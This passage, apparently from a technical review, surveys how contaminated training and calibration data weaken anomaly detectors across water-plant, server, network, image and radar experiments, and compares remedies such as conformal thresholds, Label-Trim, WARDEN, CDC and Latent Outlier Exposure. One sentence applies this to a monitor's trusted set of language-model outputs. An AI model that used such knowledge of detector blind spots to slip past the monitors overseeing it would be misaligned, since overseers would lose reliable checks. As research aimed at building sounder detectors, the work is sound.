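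The thresholds were better than most operators could set, because the validation set contained about 8,000 labelled attack readings. An operator who had those readings would probably also have noticed the attacks in the training data. The researchers chose a new threshold for each model, so the losses in the table come mostly from damage to the ranking. Setting the threshold on contaminated data could increase these losses.

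The two autoencoders also had an advantage because Ozbek and colleagues chose their final settings partly by validation F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which they didn't do for the other detectors. That may be one reason the LSTM autoencoder held up well under this kind of injection up to 5%.

### Near-copies of the test attacks

The random split is a more serious problem, because the readings form a time series. Successive readings from a slowly filling tank are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) calls this "adjacency leakage". According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, experiments have shown that such leakage can raise F1 and AUROC well above their values under a chronological split.

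On SWaT, the leakage probably raises the clean scores and makes them drop further under contamination. Normal test readings have near-copies among the normal training readings, so they look very normal. The attack readings injected into the training set come from the same 36 attacks as those in the test set, though no injected reading is in both sets.

An attack lasts about 1,500 readings on average. At 1% contamination, the training data for the neighbour-based detectors includes roughly 500 attack readings, or about 14 per attack. That is enough to fill the neighbourhoods of the nearest-neighbour detector and of ABOD, which uses ten neighbours. Local outlier factor uses 20, but longer attacks contribute more than 14 readings each and account for most of the attack readings in the test set.

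How much of the collapse this explains has to be inferred, because Ozbek and colleagues list the split among their limitations but did not repeat the experiment with each attack kept wholly on one side of it. In small amounts, similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection, which fits the explanation. The attack readings closest to the average may well come from only a few attacks, which would leave the other attacks without close matches in the training set. At 10%, this method uses up to 72% of the available attack readings, and the neighbour-based detectors fail too.

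The effect of overlap also depends on the detector. Near-copies matter most to detectors that can miss an anomaly because the training set contains a few close matches to it. On the same split, the plain autoencoder's F1 declined gradually to 0.57 at 10% random injection, and isolation forest lost nothing.

The LSTM autoencoder's normal data and test data follow the original time order, which makes its clean score more trustworthy. But its contaminants come from a random training split of all the attacks, so some of them may be the same readings it is later tested on. They are also appended to the normal data in an order that, under random injection, may not resemble a real attack. The drop in its score from 0.881 to 0.440 is therefore hard to interpret.

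Image experiments give more direct evidence about near-copies. *SoftPatch* (2024) added copies of defective test images to the training set of PatchCore, a detector that stores image patches, and left the originals in the test set. PatchCore's detection score was 0.760 when the copies differed from the originals only by added noise, 0.848 with noise and blur, and 0.950 with rotated copies. The defects were the same in each case, so most of the loss with noise alone depended on how closely the copies matched the originals.

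*SoftPatch+* (2024) defends keeping these images in the test set. It argues that image collections are small and contain few similar defects, so removing the overlap makes a test less like a real factory, where the same defect recurs. That is a fair reason to include recurring defects, but two scratches made by the same faulty machine differ in ways that two copies of one photograph don't. The rotation experiment shows how much such differences can matter.

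The SWaT losses are thus best read as the detection lost after missing an attack that is still going on. The loss is probably smaller for a later attack of the same type, and smaller still for a new type.

### Trucks and servers

*Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of machine faults in a transductive and a held-out setting. In the transductive setting, an autoencoder reached an AUPRC of 0.41 and isolation forest 0.37 on data from Scania trucks, where the anomalies are failures of the air pressure system. On the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), which has sensor readings from 28 servers, they reached 0.46 and 0.42. These figures compare detectors on contaminated data, but without results on a clean version, we can't tell how much the contamination reduced detection.

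In the held-out experiment, the researchers kept the test data fixed and raised the contamination of the training data in steps. The table shows the change in AUPRC relative to the lowest contamination level they tried, 1.7% for the truck data and 4.5% for the server data.

| Detector | Trucks, 14.5% | Servers, 14.8% | Trucks, 45.9% | Servers, 49.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | −29% | −24% | −55% | −29% |
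| One-class SVM | −35% | −21% | −69% | −48% |
| Isolation forest | −3% | −15% | −14% | −39% |

Isolation forest again performs well on the trucks despite contamination, but on the servers it does worse than the autoencoder at the highest contamination level shown. Its perfect record on SWaT therefore doesn't guarantee similar results on other data. Donné and colleagues write that contamination had a much smaller effect on the servers on average. That is true for the autoencoder and the one-class support vector machine, but contamination had a larger effect on isolation forest on the servers.

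These losses are hard to compare with those on SWaT for two reasons. First, the curves begin at 1.7% and 4.5% contamination, while on SWaT much of the loss had already occurred at 1%. Second, the researchers raised the contamination by removing normal examples instead of adding anomalies. They discarded 98% of the normal training examples to get from 1.7% to 45.9% on the trucks, and 90% to reach 14.5%. Some of the loss may therefore come from having too little normal data.

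Donné and colleagues also looked at why detection fell more on some servers than on others. For each server, they divided the average distance between normal readings by the average distance between anomalies. This ratio is low when anomalies are far apart compared with normal readings. The autoencoder's AUPRC tended to fall faster on servers with a low ratio, with a correlation of 0.40. The ratio accounts for only 16% of the variation between servers, and the researchers treat the result as a hint.

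This is compatible with the examples in which clustered anomalies did the most harm. A server with several separate incidents has several tight groups of anomalies that are far apart, so the average distance between its anomalies is large even though each group is compact enough to make a similar reading look normal. Tight groups may also have done most of their damage below 4.5%, where these curves begin.

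### Earlier curves from network, tabular and radar data

Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, used a cleaner design, setting aside 20% or 40% of the attacks as a source of contaminants and keeping those out of the test set. They raised the contamination from 0% to 12% without changing the test set's mix of attacks and normal traffic. They chose each threshold to maximize F1 on a labelled fifth of the test set, measured performance on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

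| Detector | KDDCUP, 0% → 12% | NSL-KDD, 0% → 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0% → 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 0.94 → 0.41 | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.42 → 0.16 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.23 |
| DSEBM | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.33 → 0.32 |

NSL-KDD is a revised version of KDDCUP without its many duplicate records. DAGMM loses far more than DSEBM on KDDCUP but less than DSEBM on NSL-KDD, so a ranking of detectors by robustness can change even between two versions of the same data. DSEBM's score stays steady on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but that is little reason to prefer it, since the score was so low to begin with.

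In *Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on tabular data with 2% to 10% contamination. They used half of the anomalies for testing and the other half as contaminants. AUROC mostly fell as contamination rose, though some curves fluctuated. Nearly all the curves were flat on two datasets of online reviews. In the main experiment, which used clean training data, the best detectors on these datasets reached an AUROC of only 0.61 and 0.66, so the scores had little room to fall toward the chance level of 0.5.

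When Xu and colleagues ran out of contaminants, they made new ones by swapping 5% of the features between two real anomalies. Thyroid has 93 anomalies, and reaching 10% contamination would take about 200, so more than three quarters of the contaminants would have to be synthetic. Because Thyroid has only six features, and 5% of six is less than one, each synthetic anomaly must either copy a real one exactly or differ from it in very few values. The curve for such a dataset partly measures the effect of repeating the same few anomalies.

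*Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2022) reports a small loss. The experiment used simulated radar echoes from four types of helicopter-like target, which differed in their number of rotor blades, and treated one type as normal. Adding 1% contamination from one other type to the training data lowered Deep SVDD's AUROC from 83.0 to 80.8 out of 100. When these examples were labelled as anomalies, the same detector's AUROC rose to 93.9.

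Only one type of anomaly contaminated the training set, but the test set contained anomalies of all three types, though not the contaminants themselves. The AUROC is the average over these types, which are about equally common, so it can hide a larger loss on one of them. If the whole loss fell on the contaminating type, that type's AUROC dropped by about 7 points. Bauw and colleagues also kept the training epoch with the best AUROC on labelled validation data, which may have reduced the loss.

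### Why the losses differ

The experiments differ too much for a single figure to describe how much detection is lost at, say, 5% contamination. One important difference is how similar the anomalies hidden in the training set are to those in the test set.

| Experiment | Where the hidden anomalies come from | Relation to the test anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Ozbek and colleagues, single readings | Random attack readings | Different readings from the same attacks |
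| *SoftPatch* | Test images, altered | Copies of the same defects |
| Donné and colleagues, servers | Training data | Different servers |
| Nkashama and colleagues | A separate random share of the attacks | Different records, possibly from the same attack |
| Xu and colleagues | Half the anomalies, plus synthetic ones | Different examples, some perhaps near-copies |
| Bauw and colleagues | One anomalous class | Same class for a third of the test anomalies |

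*IMPACT* (2026) contaminated time-series data with anomalies selected from the test anomalies. It attributes the loss to missed test anomalies that resemble the contaminants. The SWaT results show that the type of detector also matters, but a detector that is robust on one dataset isn't reliably robust on another.

The same loss of detection can look large or small depending on the metric. In the synthetic test by Thimonier and colleagues, F1 fell much further than AUROC. This makes two recent results on text hard to compare. On system logs, *ContraLog* (2026) reports that F1 fell only moderately at up to 2% contamination but dropped to 62% at 5%. On spam emails, *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) reports that AUROC stayed above 0.95 at every level from 1% to 5%. The email detector may be more robust, but we can't conclude that from these figures, because a detector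 with an AUROC of 0.95 can still have a poor F1 when anomalies are rare.

Experiments also differ in how they set the threshold. Unlike reusing the clean model's threshold, choosing a new one for each model using labelled data can compensate for a general shift in the scores.

### A fair contamination experiment

A better experiment would first split the data by incident, so that all the readings from one attack, or all the records from one recording session, go either to the pool of contaminants or to the test set. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does something similar for network traffic. It assigns whole recordings to training or testing and compares the results with those from a random split, which shows how much leakage inflates the scores. For a monitor's trusted set of language-model outputs, the natural unit to split by might be a whole conversation.

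Leaving a gap between training and test readings is a weaker remedy. *ShaTS* (2025) divides SWaT into blocks of 1,000 time steps, uses 80% of each block for training and validation and 20% for testing, and leaves 50-step gaps between the subsets. This removes the closest copies, but an attack that lasts 1,500 readings can still appear in both the training and test data. Even a strictly chronological split can mislead when each class comes from its own recording session, as in one of the datasets in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, because a detector may recognise the session instead of the attack.

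The test set should then stay the same at every level of contamination, and so should the normal training examples. With $n_0$ normal examples, a training contamination of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$m = \frac{\varepsilon\,n_0}{1-\varepsilon}$$

added anomalies. For 9,000 normal examples and 10% contamination, $m$ is 1,000. The training set grows by a ninth, which is a much smaller disturbance than discarding most of the normal data. To check whether the extra size matters, an experimenter can add 1,000 further normal examples instead and see whether the score changes.

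Papers should also say what their contamination percentage is a percentage of. Chae and colleagues distinguish between measuring contamination as a percentage of the final training set and as a percentage of the clean set it is added to. Ozbek and colleagues use the second definition, so their 10% is 9.1% of the final set. They also keep the number of normal examples fixed when they add contamination, so their design is sound in this respect.

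The next step is to vary the type of anomaly. Let $A_{0j}$ be the AUROC on test anomalies of type $j$ after clean training, and $A_{ij}$ the AUROC on the same anomalies after contamination with type $i$. The loss is

$$L_{ij} = A_{0j} - A_{ij}$$

The losses with $i = j$ show how much detection suffers when a type of anomaly missed in the training data appears again, and those with $i \ne j$ show whether the contamination also hides other types. In the radar experiment, separate figures for the three anomalous types would have shown how the 2-point loss was divided among them.

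If a type has several incidents, the experimenter can also compare contaminants from the test incident with contaminants from another incident of the same type. The difference in detection loss between the two measures the effect of near-copies. Using contaminants from the test incident deliberately breaks the rule about splitting by incident, so the experimenter needs to report those results separately.

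Real data often make this difficult. The water-quality benchmark *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) has five types of attack, but only one of them occurs in the last fifth of its record, which a chronological split reserves for testing. To test on an unseen type, the benchmark therefore collects that type's examples from the whole record and keeps them all out of training. The same approach would work for the losses with $i \ne j$. For $i = j$, the training and test sets each need at least one incident of the type, so the record must contain at least two.

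Each comparison also needs several runs. In the radar experiment, Deep SVDD's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 7 points, three times the loss from contamination. Experimenters could remove much of that noise by using the same normal examples, test set and random seed for the clean and contaminated versions, then averaging the differences. Dividing SWaT's 36 attacks evenly among contamination, validation and testing would leave only 12 for each. The result could then depend heavily on which attacks were in each group, so the experimenter would have to repeat the experiment with many different divisions.

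## Choosing settings and thresholds without labelled anomalies

Labelled anomalies can improve a detector's score even when the detector trains only on normal data. For example, Ozbek and colleagues used labelled attacks to set their thresholds, and Bauw and colleagues used labelled validation data to decide which training epoch to keep. Someone without labelled anomalies can't do either, and may not be able to match the published scores.

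Unsupervised detectors most often rely on labels in the search for good settings, such as the number of neighbours or the width of a kernel. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing the number of neighbours changed the performance of local outlier factor tenfold. It also lists four tools for automatically tuning unsupervised detectors, all of which need true labels. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) calls its own unsupervised detectors "not truly unsupervised" because it used labels to help choose their settings.

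Choosing settings by their scores on the test set adds a further bias. Suppose 25 settings are equally good, and chance moves the measured AUROC of each one independently, with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.06 above the true value. Real settings share a test set, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Evaluating the chosen setting on a separate test set removes this bias, but choosing it still required labelled anomalies.

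With only normal data, a developer can measure each setting's false-positive rate but not its recall. Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for recall. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), on sounds inside electric vehicles, points out that a low error on healthy recordings does not show how well a model detects faults. An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly would have the lowest possible error and detect nothing. *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls some settings "untunable", including the size of an autoencoder's compressed code and the number of trees in an isolation forest.

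Developers can sometimes use labels from another dataset. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) tunes detectors on battery data with labelled outliers, then applies the settings that did best on average to unlabelled battery data. Röchner and colleagues argue that this kind of transfer is sound if the datasets have the same type of anomaly and the same kind of data. They think existing ways of choosing a model without labels have only limited benefit.

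### Fourteen algorithms with and without labelled outliers

In 2023, Marques and colleagues measured how much performance drops without labels. They compared seven algorithms designed for normal-only training, including SVDD and the Gaussian mixture model (which fits several bell curves), with seven designed to find outliers in unlabelled data, including local outlier factor and isolation forest. To adapt the outlier detectors, they computed all densities and distances within the training set in advance and scored each new example separately, so new examples couldn't change the model or affect one another's scores.

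They used 50 data sources to build 200 tasks with one class as normal, and 157 with one class as the anomaly and the others as normal. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and used the rest to choose settings. When they used labels, they picked the setting with the best cross-validated AUROC on normal examples and outliers together, which they describe as the usual practice in the literature. They then fitted the final model to the normal examples only.

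Without labels, they used artificial outliers. The estimated error of a setting is

$$\hat{e} = (1-\beta)\,\hat{f} + \beta\,\hat{m}$$

where $\hat f$ is the fraction of normal examples that the model flags, $\hat m$ is the fraction of artificial outliers that it misses, and $\beta$ is the weight on missed outliers. Marques and colleagues tried three ways of making the outliers:

- Uniform objects: draw 100,000 points evenly from the smallest ball that encloses the training data.
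- Perturbation: add random noise to every training example, enough for a simple ball-shaped boundary to reject half of them.
- Self-adaptive data shifting (SDS): find training examples at the edge of the data and push them outwards, towards lower density. SDS also moves examples inwards and uses these as its artificial normal data.

Estimates from uniform objects become less reliable as the number of features grows. Suppose a model accepts a ball with half the radius of the enclosing ball. With five features, the smaller ball contains about 3,125 of the 100,000 points. With 20 features, it contains about 0.1 points on average, so the estimate can't distinguish this model from one that accepts an even smaller region.

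The table shows mean AUROC on the tasks with one normal class, from Marques and colleagues' supplement. The bottom row is a simple average over the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Labelled outliers | SDS | Uniform objects | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SVDD | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
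| Isolation forest | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All 14 algorithms | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Choosing settings without labels lowers performance by about 0.03 on average. ABOD is unaffected because it has almost nothing to tune, while Deep SVDD's performance drops the most. Marques and colleagues conclude that developers can choose models effectively without outliers, and that SDS is the best method for doing so. The averages support a weaker claim about SDS, because it clearly helps SVDD but the three methods are within about 0.01 of each other for most other algorithms.

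Averages also hide large differences between datasets. On Biomed, a medical dataset of 194 examples, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.85 with labels and 0.58 with any of the three substitutes. On Cancer, with 198 examples, the Gaussian mixture scored higher without labels (0.72) than with them (0.51). With datasets this small, even a search that uses true labels can pick a bad setting.

I'd be cautious about the 0.03 for two further reasons. The labelled outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, so the figure measures how much labels help when future anomalies resemble past ones. Also, none of the four selection procedures used fixed default settings. If defaults also averaged 0.80, choosing settings with artificial outliers would have given no improvement.

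The best algorithm depends on the task. With labelled outliers and several classes as normal, the Gaussian mixture and local outlier factor tied at 0.83, and isolation forest fell to 0.75. On datasets with more than 200 features, a method that searches subsets of the features for outliers came first with 0.94. Isolation forest tied for first on larger datasets, but there were only 13 of these and the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

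Combining the algorithms avoids having to choose one. Marques and colleagues ranked the test examples with every algorithm, then scored each example by summing $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ across the algorithms. This ensemble matched the Gaussian mixture's mean AUROC of 0.87, and reached 0.89 when they dropped the members with below-average AUROC. Both figures relied on labels, but the ensemble was still among the best when they used artificial outliers to choose its members and their settings.

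### Earlier comparisons

Janssens and colleagues (2009), in *Outlier detection with one-class classifiers from ML and KDD*, found that local outlier factor and SVDD performed best of five methods. Swersky, Marques and colleagues (2016), in *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification methods*, reached conclusions that only partly agreed with these.

*A Study of Unsupervised Outlier Detection for One-Class Classification* (Swersky, 2018) repeated experiments from 2009. The results varied a lot from run to run, so the study replaced five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation with 30 repetitions of ten-fold. SVDD, which had tied with local outlier factor in 2009, was now ahead of it. A method that compares a point's distance to its nearest neighbour with that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour fell from near the top to last. Of 11 methods, Swersky recommends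 SVDD and plain nearest-neighbour distance, which is much simpler and did about as well.

In the 2023 comparison, SVDD stayed near the top, but the Gaussian mixture overtook nearest-neighbour distance. This may be partly because the mixture could use up to 25 Gaussians, while the earlier study fitted only one. The single Gaussian's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.77 when the normal data came from several classes. The datasets also changed between the two studies, so comparing their rankings doesn't isolate the effect of using more Gaussians.

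All three studies used labelled outliers to choose the settings behind these rankings. SVDD's consistent success is less useful to someone without labels, because SVDD was among the worst methods in the 2023 comparison when its settings were chosen using uniform objects or perturbation instead.

### Where to put the threshold

A well-chosen model can still have a bad threshold. Marques and colleagues also measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, which judges the flags instead of the ranking:

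$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect flags and about 0 for random ones. The ten payments with the threshold at 0.52 would have an MCC of 0.36. SVDD and local outlier factor had nearly the same mean AUROC, 0.85 and 0.84, but their mean MCCs were 0.32 and 0.49. Marques and colleagues attribute SVDD's lower MCC to its built-in boundary, which can leave many normal examples outside even if all the anomalies are further out. A narrow kernel probably contributes, since it wraps the boundary tightly around individual training points.

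A common remedy is to ignore the built-in boundary and set the threshold at a quantile of the scores of normal examples. With 1,000 normal examples, a threshold at the 50th highest score should flag about 5% of new normal examples. These 1,000 examples should be held out from training because many detectors fit their training examples more closely than new ones. A threshold based on training scores would therefore be too low and cause extra false alarms.

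If the training data are unlabelled, users often assume a contamination rate and set the threshold to flag that share of the training data. This threshold can be wrong even if the detector ranks perfectly. Suppose a bank assumes 5%, and its detector scores every fraud above every honest payment. If only 1% of the training payments are frauds, the threshold falls among the honest ones and the detector flags about 4% of new honest payments. If 10% are frauds, the threshold falls in the middle of the frauds and the detector misses half of them.

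With labelled anomalies, one can search for the threshold that gives the best F1, but the result depends on the anomaly rate in the labelled data, as the KDDCUP experiments showed.

A single threshold sometimes has to work under several conditions. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) proposes using a machine's normal recordings to choose a detector whose threshold is balanced across recording domains. It still describes choosing detectors without labels as an open problem, and cites a failed attempt in the same field that used a substitute validation set.

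### A guarantee on false alarms

A quantile is only an estimate, and with few normal examples it can be far off. The conformal p-values that Bashari and colleagues use take the number of examples into account. Without ties, the p-value is the new example's rank, counted from the highest score, divided by $n+1$. Suppose the calibration set is clean and the new example is normal, drawn independently from the same distribution. Every rank from 1 to $n+1$ is then equally likely, so flagging whenever $\hat p \le \alpha$ gives

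$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With only 49 honest payments and $\alpha = 0.01$, the smallest possible p-value is 1/50, so the rule never flags anything. A target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration examples.

The guarantee holds for any detector, including one that assigns random scores, so it gives no information about recall. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a target of 2%, the actual false-positive rate varies around the target from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for sets of 99 payments and 0.14 points for sets of 9,999.

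Hidden anomalies in the calibration set reduce recall most when $\alpha$ is smaller than the contamination rate, because the threshold then falls among the anomalies' scores. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Bashari and colleagues, removing every anomaly from a calibration set with 5% contamination multiplied recall by 1.96 when $\alpha$ was 1%, but by only 1.45 when $\alpha$ was 3%.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration examples to remove anomalies also removes some normal examples. Suppose again that there are 99 calibration payments, three of them frauds, and that the detector gives the frauds low scores. Deleting the top three scores then removes three legitimate payments. A new legitimate payment is now flagged if it scores above the fourth highest of the original 96 legitimate scores, which happens 4.1% of the time instead of the intended 2%.

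Bashari and colleagues therefore have someone check the 50 highest-scoring examples and delete only the confirmed anomalies, a method they call Label-Trim. The table gives averages over the six image tests with a target of 1%. The three numbers in each cell are for 1%, 3% and 5% contamination.

| Calibration set | False-positive rate | Recall relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
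| Top scores deleted unchecked | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| 50 top scores checked (Label-Trim) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Only the normal examples among 50 random ones | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| All anomalies removed | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Deleting the top-scoring examples without checking them gives the highest recall, but only because it exceeds the permitted false-positive rate. The small random sample fails completely because 50 examples can't produce a p-value as low as 0.01. Label-Trim uses the same number of labels and achieves all of the possible gain in recall at 1% contamination and about four fifths of it at 5%.

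Checking only the top scores changes the calibration set selectively, so the usual proof no longer applies. Bashari and colleagues prove a similar bound for up to $\alpha(n+1)$ labels. It has the same form as their bound for uncleaned data, but counts only the remaining anomalies and allows an extra $1/(n_0+1)$ in the false-positive rate, where $n_0$ is the number of normal calibration examples. Label-Trim does less well as contamination rises because anomalies outnumber labels. If the training data are contaminated too, the detector is also worse at placing anomalies among the examples to be checked.

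### Detectors that update themselves

Even a clean calibration set goes out of date if normal behaviour changes. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured this in 96 settings with image, text and document data. A threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate on normal training data produced a rate of 19.4% on normal test data. Setting the threshold on held-out normal test data instead produced a rate of 10.0%.

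Some detectors are designed to adapt to new data by learning from the unlabelled examples they receive. One design stores the most anomalous-looking examples from each batch in a dictionary of presumed anomalies and gives higher scores to new examples that resemble them. Suppose it stores six examples from every batch of 64. If a batch contains no anomalies, the six are unusual normal examples. Similar normal examples then get higher scores, so more of them enter the dictionary and raise such scores further.

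Balachandran models this with the dictionary's impurity $\rho$, the fraction of its entries that are really normal. The measured chance that the next entry is wrong was close to a straight line,

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

Impurity stops changing when $q(\rho) = \rho$, so for $b < 1$ it settles at

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

or at 1 if this is larger. The pooled measurements gave $a \approx 0.05$ and $b \approx 0.945$. Without reinforcement ($b = 0$), 5% of the dictionary would be wrong. With it, the formula gives about 91%, in line with the measured impurity of over 90%. Balachandran attributes the high $b$ mainly to the rule of storing a fixed share of every batch, since it was nearly the same for all kinds of data.

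The damage was worst when anomalies were rare and arrived in bursts, which Balachandran considers typical of real monitoring. Long stretches of the stream then contain no anomalies, but the detector keeps adding to its dictionary. In bursty streams with at most 10% anomalies, updating lowered the detector's AUROC by an average of 0.163. With 1% anomalies in bursts, all 96 settings got worse. In a rerun with new random seeds, the average loss was smaller, at 0.114. Detectors that instead stored the most normal-looking examples lost only 0.026.

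The dictionary detector's false-positive rate fell towards zero because the detector had almost stopped flagging anything. An operator who counts only false alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

Balachandran tested two remedies. The first, WARDEN, is a gated detector that compares each candidate for the dictionary with a fixed reserve of normal examples, never with the dictionary itself, so mistakes can't reinforce one another. The second, CDC, keeps the detector unchanged and resets the threshold from recent unlabelled scores.

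| Threshold or detector | Mean false-positive rate, target 10% |
|---|---|
| Threshold from normal training data | 19.4% |
| Threshold from held-out normal test data | 10.0% |
| WARDEN | 5.6% |
| CDC | 4.2% |

WARDEN kept impurity at or below 11.1% in the main experiments. Its false-positive rate should be compared with the 10.0%, not the 19.4%, because its reserve also consisted of held-out normal test data. Even when protected, the dictionary brought no benefit on these data. WARDEN splits its false-alarm budget between the original score and the dictionary, and spending the whole budget on the original score, without updating the detector, would have given a median recall 0.11 higher.

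CDC controls the false-positive rate by limiting how many examples it flags. If at most 100 of the last 1,000 examples are anomalies, at least 900 are normal. Flagging only the top 90 then keeps the false-positive rate at or below 10%, even if all 90 are normal. In general, for a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, CDC flags a share $\alpha(1-\hat\pi)$ of the stream, less a margin for sampling error, where $\hat\pi$ is an upper estimate of the share of anomalies.

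To estimate that share, CDC computes p-values against the old normal data. About half of the normal examples should have a p-value above 0.5, and a shortfall suggests anomalies. A change in normal behaviour can also cause a shortfall, which makes the estimate too high and the threshold more conservative. Balachandran tested CDC on the 1,695 runs in which at most 10% of the stream was anomalous and the old threshold gave a false-positive rate of at least 12%. The false-positive rate with CDC stayed below the target in every run, but median recall was only 67% of that achievable with the ideal threshold.

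Some of that loss is unavoidable without labels. Imagine a stream in which more examples than before score above the old threshold. Normal behaviour may have changed, or a share $\pi$ of the stream may be anomalies that look just like the most unusual normal examples. The unlabelled scores can be identical in the two cases. To be safe in the first case, a detector can flag at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the stream. In the second case, a fraction $\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)$ of the stream lies above the old threshold, with anomalies and normal examples mixed evenly, so recall can be at most

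$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 5% anomalies, this is 69%. Real anomalies are usually easier to distinguish from normal data, so the limit is often higher in practice. Operators have to label some of the high-scoring examples to find out which case they are in.

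## Learning from data known to contain anomalies

A developer may know that a training set contains anomalies without knowing which examples they are. The developer can treat every example as normal, have the detector search the training set for likely anomalies, or have it compare the training set with a second, clean set. A few labelled anomalies, or stand-ins for them, can also help.

### Filtering and retraining

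The simplest remedy for contamination is to fit a detector to all the data, delete the examples with the highest anomaly scores, and refit the detector to the rest. If anomalies distort the second fit less than the first, another round should find anomalies that the first round missed.

How much contamination a round removes depends on where the anomalies lie. Suppose we fit the earlier ten-feature Gaussian detector to 1,000 payments that include 100 frauds, each shifted by 5 from the centre. If the shifts go in random directions, the 100 highest-scoring payments include about 88 frauds and 12 honest payments. If the shifts all go in the same direction, they include about 39 frauds and 61 honest payments, because the frauds stretch the fitted curve in that direction. Deleting those 100 payments lowers the contamination from 10% to 1.3% in the first case but only to 6.8% in the second.

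The honest payments that the filter deletes are the most unusual ones, and may include every payment from a group of customers who use a rare currency. A detector retrained without any such payments gives them even higher scores, so the bank keeps raising false alarms about the same customers. The overall false-positive rate may hardly show this, because if the group makes 1% of all honest payments, flagging every one of them adds at most one percentage point.

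Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, reweight examples instead of deleting them. All weights start at 1. After each round of training, an example with anomaly score $s$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(s-m)}}$$

where $m$ is the median score and $a$ depends on how widely the scores spread. The method needs no contamination rate, and a misjudged normal example keeps some influence. However, an example with the median score always gets a weight of one half. The more unusual half of the training set therefore always counts for less than that, even if the data are clean.

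### Latent Outlier Exposure

Filtering suspected anomalies out of the training set discards any information they could provide about anomalies. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, keep these examples in training and treat them as abnormal data.

The method (LOE) uses two losses that share one neural network. The first, $\mathcal{L}_n$, is low when the network treats an example as normal, and the second, $\mathcal{L}_a$, is low when it treats the example as an anomaly. For Deep SVDD, which maps normal data close to a centre $c$, they are

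$$\mathcal{L}_n(x) = \|\phi(x)-c\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_a(x) = \frac{1}{\|\phi(x)-c\|^2}$$

Each of the $N$ training examples has an unknown label $y_i$, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous. LOE looks for the network weights and the labels that together minimise

$$\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathcal{L}_n(x_i) + y_i\,\mathcal{L}_a(x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_i = \hat\varepsilon N$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate that the user assumes. Without this constraint, the network could map every example to $c$ and call them all normal, or map every example far away and call them all anomalies. Either would make the loss almost zero.

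Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the network fixed and choose the labels. Changing a label from normal to anomalous changes the total loss by $\mathcal{L}_a - \mathcal{L}_n$, so the best choice is to label the $\hat\varepsilon N$ examples with the largest $\mathcal{L}_n - \mathcal{L}_a$ as anomalies.
2. Hold the labels fixed and adjust the network weights slightly to lower the loss.

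In practice, LOE does this separately on each small batch of training data, which introduces some errors. A random batch of 100 examples from data with 10% contamination contains ten anomalies on average, with a standard deviation of three. If a batch contains only seven, LOE still labels ten examples as anomalies, so at least three of them are normal.

After training, the anomaly score is $\mathcal{L}_n$ alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training set.

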